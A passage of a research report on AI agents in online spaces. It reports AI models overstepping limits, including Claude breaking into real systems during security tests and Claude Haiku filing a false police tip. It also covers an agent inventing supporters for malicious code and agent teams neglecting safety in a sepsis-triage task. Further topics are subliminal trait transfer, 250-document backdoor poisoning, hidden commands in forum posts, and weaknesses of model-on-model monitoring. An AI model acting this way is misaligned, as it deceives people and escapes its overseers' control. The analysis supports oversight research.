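Models can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

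Their explanation depends on both models starting from the same parameters. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the model's outputs change with its parameters. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

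Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never goes against the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. This is not guaranteed if the student starts from different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different origins.

Later work found some transfer between models that weren't copies of each other, but it was much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of students were more likely to name the animal than any comparable control was, and among those the median increase in probability was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in their starting parameters and the order of their training data,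 only 19% of students were more likely to name it than any comparable control was, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Learning a skill showed the same dependence on a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions became better at counting letters, with accuracy rising from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it could learn the task from direct training.

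Researchers have disputed how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of an adapter, and usually weakened when the student's prompt differed from the one in training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter, but full training did transfer the preference with far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full training, so the effect isn't limited to adapters, though it depends heavily on the training method.

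The risk that a model picks up an unwanted trait from agents' posts in a web crawl depends mostly on whether it shares a base model with the agents that wrote them. A new model trained from scratch has different starting parameters from the models behind the posts, which also differ among themselves. The risk is greater when an operator fine-tunes a model on posts by agents already running on that model. Removing posts that openly express the trait might then not be enough.

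### The supply of new human text

Agents' text matters more to future training corpora because people are adding less public writing to some question-and-answer sites than they used to. When someone asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on one of these sites, there is no public answer for the next crawl to collect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that the chatbot affected less.

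Site owners are also blocking crawlers from existing text. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off-limits to crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking can raise the machine-written share of a crawl even if nobody publishes more machine-written text. If 24 of 100 pages are machine-written and the owners of 20 human-written pages block the crawler, the share rises from 24% to 30%, or 24 of 80 pages.

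Human text is still abundant. If roughly a quarter of the usable pages in a typical crawl contain machine text, about 1.2 billion pages don't. But many of those are old pages that crawlers have captured before, so they add little about recent events.

Crawls from before 2022 are valuable because developers can trust that people wrote the text without running a detector on each page. Pangram's commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 pages from these crawls as AI-generated, which suggests that almost all of the text is human.

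### What each remedy preserves

No single remedy provides text that is human, recent and broad:

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Archives from before 2022 | Almost purely human text on a wide range of subjects | Everything that happened later |
| Provenance labels | The choice of how much machine text to use | Publishers must cooperate, and copied text can lose its label |
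| Licensed human data | New human writing, including from sites that block crawlers | Payment, narrower coverage, and the risk that contributors use chatbots |
| Filtering with detectors | Recent pages that the detector doesn't flag | Computing or fees, and human text that it wrongly flags |
| Down-weighting agent platforms | The rest of the crawl, plus a sample of agents' posts | Machine text on all other sites |

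A developer down-weights a platform by sampling its pages less often than others. A forum with 0.2% of the pages would fall to about 0.02% if the developer sampled its pages a tenth as often. This takes almost no work, because the developer needs only the forum's address. It also barely changes the machine share of the crawl, which would fall from 23.6% to about 23.4% even if the developer removed the forum entirely.

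Keeping a forum's share of the training data small does not protect against deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger. Anyone with an agent could post that many on an open forum. If a developer has no particular use for the forum's posts, excluding them is safer than down-weighting them.

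Brach and colleagues recommend treating agent platforms much like other unfiltered social media, but with added checks for leaked credentials and for pages that mostly link to one another. Their control experiment is too limited to strongly support treating the platforms alike, but checking for credentials is worthwhile either way, because a leaked password is harmful whoever posted it.

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples of AI behaviour to the pretraining data lowered misalignment more than removing bad ones with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the documents. The added documents reduced average performance across seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They teach a model how to act but can't replace missing facts.

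A sensible corpus would keep the old archives in full and add licensed or carefully checked recent text.

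## What human overseers can see, attribute and stop

To oversee an online environment, people have to notice that something is going wrong, find out who is responsible, and stop it. When most participants are agents, problems are harder to notice because agents write faster than people can read, and harder to attribute because an account no longer implies that a person is behind it. A thousand agents can be easier to stop than a thousand people, but only if the agents all take instructions from the same place.

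### The reading load

In the week after 25 February, agents on Moltbook wrote an average of 31,629 posts a day. At one minute per post, reading them all would have taken about 66 reviewers working eight-hour days. At the same rate, reading the 2.2 million comments that arrived on the busiest day in early February would have taken about 4,600 reviewers. By October, agents were writing about 10,000 posts a day, which 21 reviewers could have read in full.

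A company of Meta's size can afford 66 reviewers, but a single writer can multiply their workload at almost no cost. It would take one reviewer about 274 working days to read the 131,399 comments from the four accounts that flooded Moltbook.

Reviewers who read posts one at a time would also miss most coordination, because each post in a coordinated burst can look ordinary on its own. They would have to compare posts with one another, and 31,629 posts form about 500 million pairs.

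### Samples and automated reviewers

A random sample measures common problems well but often misses rare ones. Suppose one reviewer reads 480 random posts a day. A problem that affects 1% of posts will turn up about five times, and the chance of missing it entirely is under 1%. But if only ten of the day's posts contain a hidden command that steals passwords, the reviewer has only about a 14% chance of seeing any of them.

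A clean sample is also weak reassurance. If a share *q* of posts is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

which drops below 5% only when *q* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 480 clean posts, *q* could still be 0.6%, or about 200 harmful posts a day. Reviewers can reduce the damage by reading the most popular posts first, because a few posts get most of the attention. They would still miss harm that needs only one reader.

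Automated review leaves people a manageable number of posts to check. Suppose 0.1% of the 31,629 posts are harmful, and a model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 28 harmful posts and 316 harmless ones, which one person can check in under six hours. It will miss about three harmful posts a day.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used this method on its own records. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read and did, found three cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Staff discovered this set in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator.

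Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute would have needed about a million working days to read all 481 million.

This method's weakness is that Claude was reviewing Claude. If a model mistakes a real website for part of a simulation, a reviewer running on a similar model may make the same mistake and miss the problem. Adding a reviewer from another developer only partly solves this, because different models share many errors.

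Simple mechanical checks avoid these weaknesses. A program that searches a transcript for public web addresses doesn't depend on a model's judgement of whether the site was real. Commands hidden in the text can also manipulate a model that reviews posts, but they can't manipulate this program.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a site where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and saying it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

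Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, already marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

The spam filter saved the investigators time, but it also kept anyone from noticing that an AI system was filing false tips. A vague, anonymous tip looks the same whether it comes from a prankster, a nervous witness or a model. The police could not trace the tips, and could learn their origin only because Anthropic keeps transcripts and reviewed them. If the agent had been running on a private owner's computer, there might have been no transcripts, or nobody might have thought to read them.

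Outsiders also have to rely on the company's account of how serious such cases are. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says these cases had minimal real-world impact. It leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it makes the assessment hard to check.

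### When writing no longer takes effort

A tip line can cope with occasional false reports partly because most people won't bother to write one. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of message that used to take effort to write, from grant proposals to insurance claims. That effort limited how many messages arrived and showed that the sender cared. AI removes most of the effort of writing a message, but the recipient still has to read it.

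A 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye examined 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of hearing back by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. But the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer responded fell by 51%. Employers relied more on applicants' work history, which is harder to fake, but this presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

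Narayanan's list also includes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project's code. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each one, as well as each security report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, ended its payments for reported flaws in January 2026, after fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports were real. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw takes more than twenty hours. Better models may raise the share of correct reports, but maintainers still have to check the correct ones.

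Agents can also produce the signs of effort and outside interest that maintainers used to rely on. During AISI's tests in July, one agent invented supporters for its malicious code.

Narayanan collected these examples to support a claim, so they don't show how many institutions have coped without trouble. Effort was never a fair filter, because it kept out people with little time or a poor command of the language as well as those with nothing to say.

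### Who notices a problem in a group of agents

If people can't read everything, agents could report problems to them, but agents on Moltbook rarely even downvote one another's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that some templates for automated password-guessing attacks stayed online, which they attribute to the lack of working votes and other social feedback.

Teams can also be less careful than one agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. Every member of a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

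No program could treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget therefore covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis.

Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A team's behaviour on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another.

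Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix what they found. In a statistical model, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which could have exaggerated the link between behaviour and outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

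Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams close to the level of single agents in nearly every case. All the models were Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with others.

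The agents in those teams at least had a common employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that each served a different person but shared a limited resource, and compared them with a single agent serving everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent per person | Remedy that helped |
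|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of achievable job value | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | Share of achievable release value | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the priority order |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |

In the computing task, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen.

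In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and made bookings, and one person had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context window at the decisive moment in only 47 to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts without changes, 45.5% succeeded. Putting a lead in charge of checkout raised this only to 47.4%, while blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

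These results don't show that one agent for everyone is always best. With the stricter instructions, the clinic teams succeeded 95% of the time, more than the single agent, though the single agent hadn't received those instructions. A single agent must also see everyone's requests, which people may not want. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that a shared workspace may not have a lead. In an open forum, nobody is responsible for the whole unless the operator appoints someone.

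Groups can also fail because their members reason too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents saw the same record and had to spread their requests for the group to complete eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Different inputs can therefore make similar agents act differently, but this did not work with the model Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice regardless.

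### What an identifier proves

Attribution means connecting an action to someone who can answer for it. Because the timing and wording of posts rarely allow this, several proposals would have agents or their text carry proof of origin:

| Method | What it proves | How it fails | Cost to anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared identifier | Nothing by itself | Anyone can copy or invent one | Low, unless it names the owner |
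| Signed request | The holder of a certain key sent it | Theft of the key, or a hidden command that takes over the agent | Depends on who knows the key's owner |
| Proof of personhood | A real person obtained the credential, ideally only one each | People sell, lend or hand it to an agent | An identity or body check at enrolment, and possible tracking across sites |
| Content label or watermark | A certain tool or publisher marked the text | Copying, rewording, or using a tool that adds no mark | Low, unless the mark identifies the user |

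Bandara and colleagues propose that agents state their identity, the person they represent and their purpose in the header of each web request, where browsers already name themselves. This would help a site treat honest agents appropriately, but a dishonest agent could still claim to be a browser.

A signature makes an agent's identity harder to fake. The operator creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent uses the secret key to compute a signature from each request's contents and time. The server checks the signature with the public key, so it can reject a request that someone has altered or resent much later.

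Signatures would also have limited the damage from Moltbook's exposed database. If the database had contained only public keys instead of the agents' tokens, someone who read it could not have used it to post as those agents. An intruder who could edit it could still have replaced the keys.

Even a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent was following its owner's instructions or a command in someone else's post. It also doesn't identify a person unless someone has checked who owns the key. On Moltbook, linking an agent to its human operator is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

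Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to give each person just one credential, for example after an official ID check or an iris scan. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a site that they have a credential without revealing which one, and can use a different pseudonym on each site. An agent forum could use such a scheme to limit how many agents each person runs. If Moltbook had allowed five per person, its first 17,000 owners could have registered at most 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million. The scheme would not show whether the person or the agent wrote a given post.

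### Labels and the European rules

A label can be a visible notice, signed data attached to a file, or a watermark in the text itself. A common watermarking method secretly divides a model's vocabulary in two at each step and makes the model favour one half. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured halves. If a text of *n* words contains *g* favoured words, the detector calculates

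*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

which is how many standard deviations the count lies above chance. If 70% of the words in a 200-word post are favoured, *z* is 5.7, which is almost impossible by chance. For a 20-word comment with the same share, *z* is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked comments would score as high. Watermarks therefore suit articles better than the short comments that fill a forum. Having another model reword the text can remove them.

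The European Union's AI Act has required some disclosure since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, developers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. A system that deals directly with people must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking rule.

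The Act fits agent-majority environments poorly. An agent that talks only to other agents isn't dealing with people, so it doesn't have to say it's an AI. Someone who runs an agent as a private hobby, as many Moltbook owners probably do, is exempt from the publishing rule. The marking rule still applies to the model's developer, but an owner who runs an open model can often switch the mark off.

### Ways to stop agents

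Rate limits stop floods only if the server enforces them, and Moltbook's server evidently didn't when four accounts flooded the site with comments. A limit per agent also does little to restrict someone with many agents. Moltbook's limit was 100 comments a day per agent, so a person with 88 agents, the average per owner in the first week, could have posted 8,800 a day without exceeding it. An effective limit has to apply to owners, which requires knowing who they are.

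An edit to a shared instruction file, whether a correction or a bad change, reaches every agent by its next visit. The evidence that agents then follow corrections is mixed.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints an early Moltbook post in which an agent pointed out a similar danger in the skill files that agents share. The post describes a scan of 286 shared skills that found one presented as a weather tool but stealing passwords and keys. The agent proposed that authors sign their skills, that each skill list the access it needs, and that a record show who wrote and checked it.

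Signatures would stop an intruder who lacks the signing key, but not a mistake by the rightful owner. Releasing changes in stages would limit the damage from either. With 12,000 active agents, Moltbook could send a new file to a random 1%, or 120 agents, and wait a few hours before sending it to the rest. The other agents would serve as the control group that earlier comparisons of Moltbook's files lacked. But urgent corrections would also arrive later, unless the operator could skip the wait.

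Shutting down the platform stops everything on it, including harmless activity. After Moltbook closed in February, a human also had to decide to bring each agent back. But closing a forum doesn't switch off the agents, which run on their owners' computers and can go elsewhere. The test-taking agents that wrote on German wikis had no forum of their own that could be shut down.

Liability works more slowly, by giving people a reason to supervise their agents before they cause harm. Moltbook's terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Such terms are an agreement between users and the platform, and they generally can't take away an outsider's right to sue someone else. Responsibility is hard to divide when an owner starts an agent, the platform writes its instructions and another company trains its model. A victim who can't identify the owner may have nobody to sue, and an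 owner without money can't pay for serious harm.

Schroeder and colleagues would put more of the pressure on platforms, which can profit when fake accounts inflate their activity figures. They suggest excluding platforms that break the rules from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that governments could use this power against platforms they dislike.

### Open access and its limits

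Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit its speed instead of blocking it. Schroeder and colleagues, though mainly concerned with malicious agents, note that openly disclosed personal AI could help people join public debates despite a language barrier or lack of time.

Blocking can also weaken oversight. If a site refuses every agent that identifies itself, agents have a reason to pose as people, and the site loses the information it needs to tell the two apart. Stricter checks also affect people who are mistaken for bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that falsely accusing people of being bots can become a way to discredit opponents.

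The case for restriction is that open access used to come with limits nobody had to write down. According to Bandara and colleagues, a visitor was one person, moved at human speed, read for personal use, and was legally and socially accountable. An owner with a hundred agents is no longer limited to one visitor or to human speed, and an agent that nobody can trace can't be held accountable. Their argument for equal access is therefore most convincing if agents also inherit a person's limits, so that someone with ten agents gets one person's allowance.

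Sites should also set different rules for reading and writing by agents. A site can handle more page requests by adding servers and charging agents for the cost, but the maintainers and detectives who receive agents' messages have limited time. Sites can therefore be fairly generous to identified agents that only read, but have good reason to set strict limits on what agents send to people. Limits also make sense on a forum that only agents read, even though its posts don't take up people's time, because the posts enter the context windows of programs that may have access to their owners' files, passwords and money.
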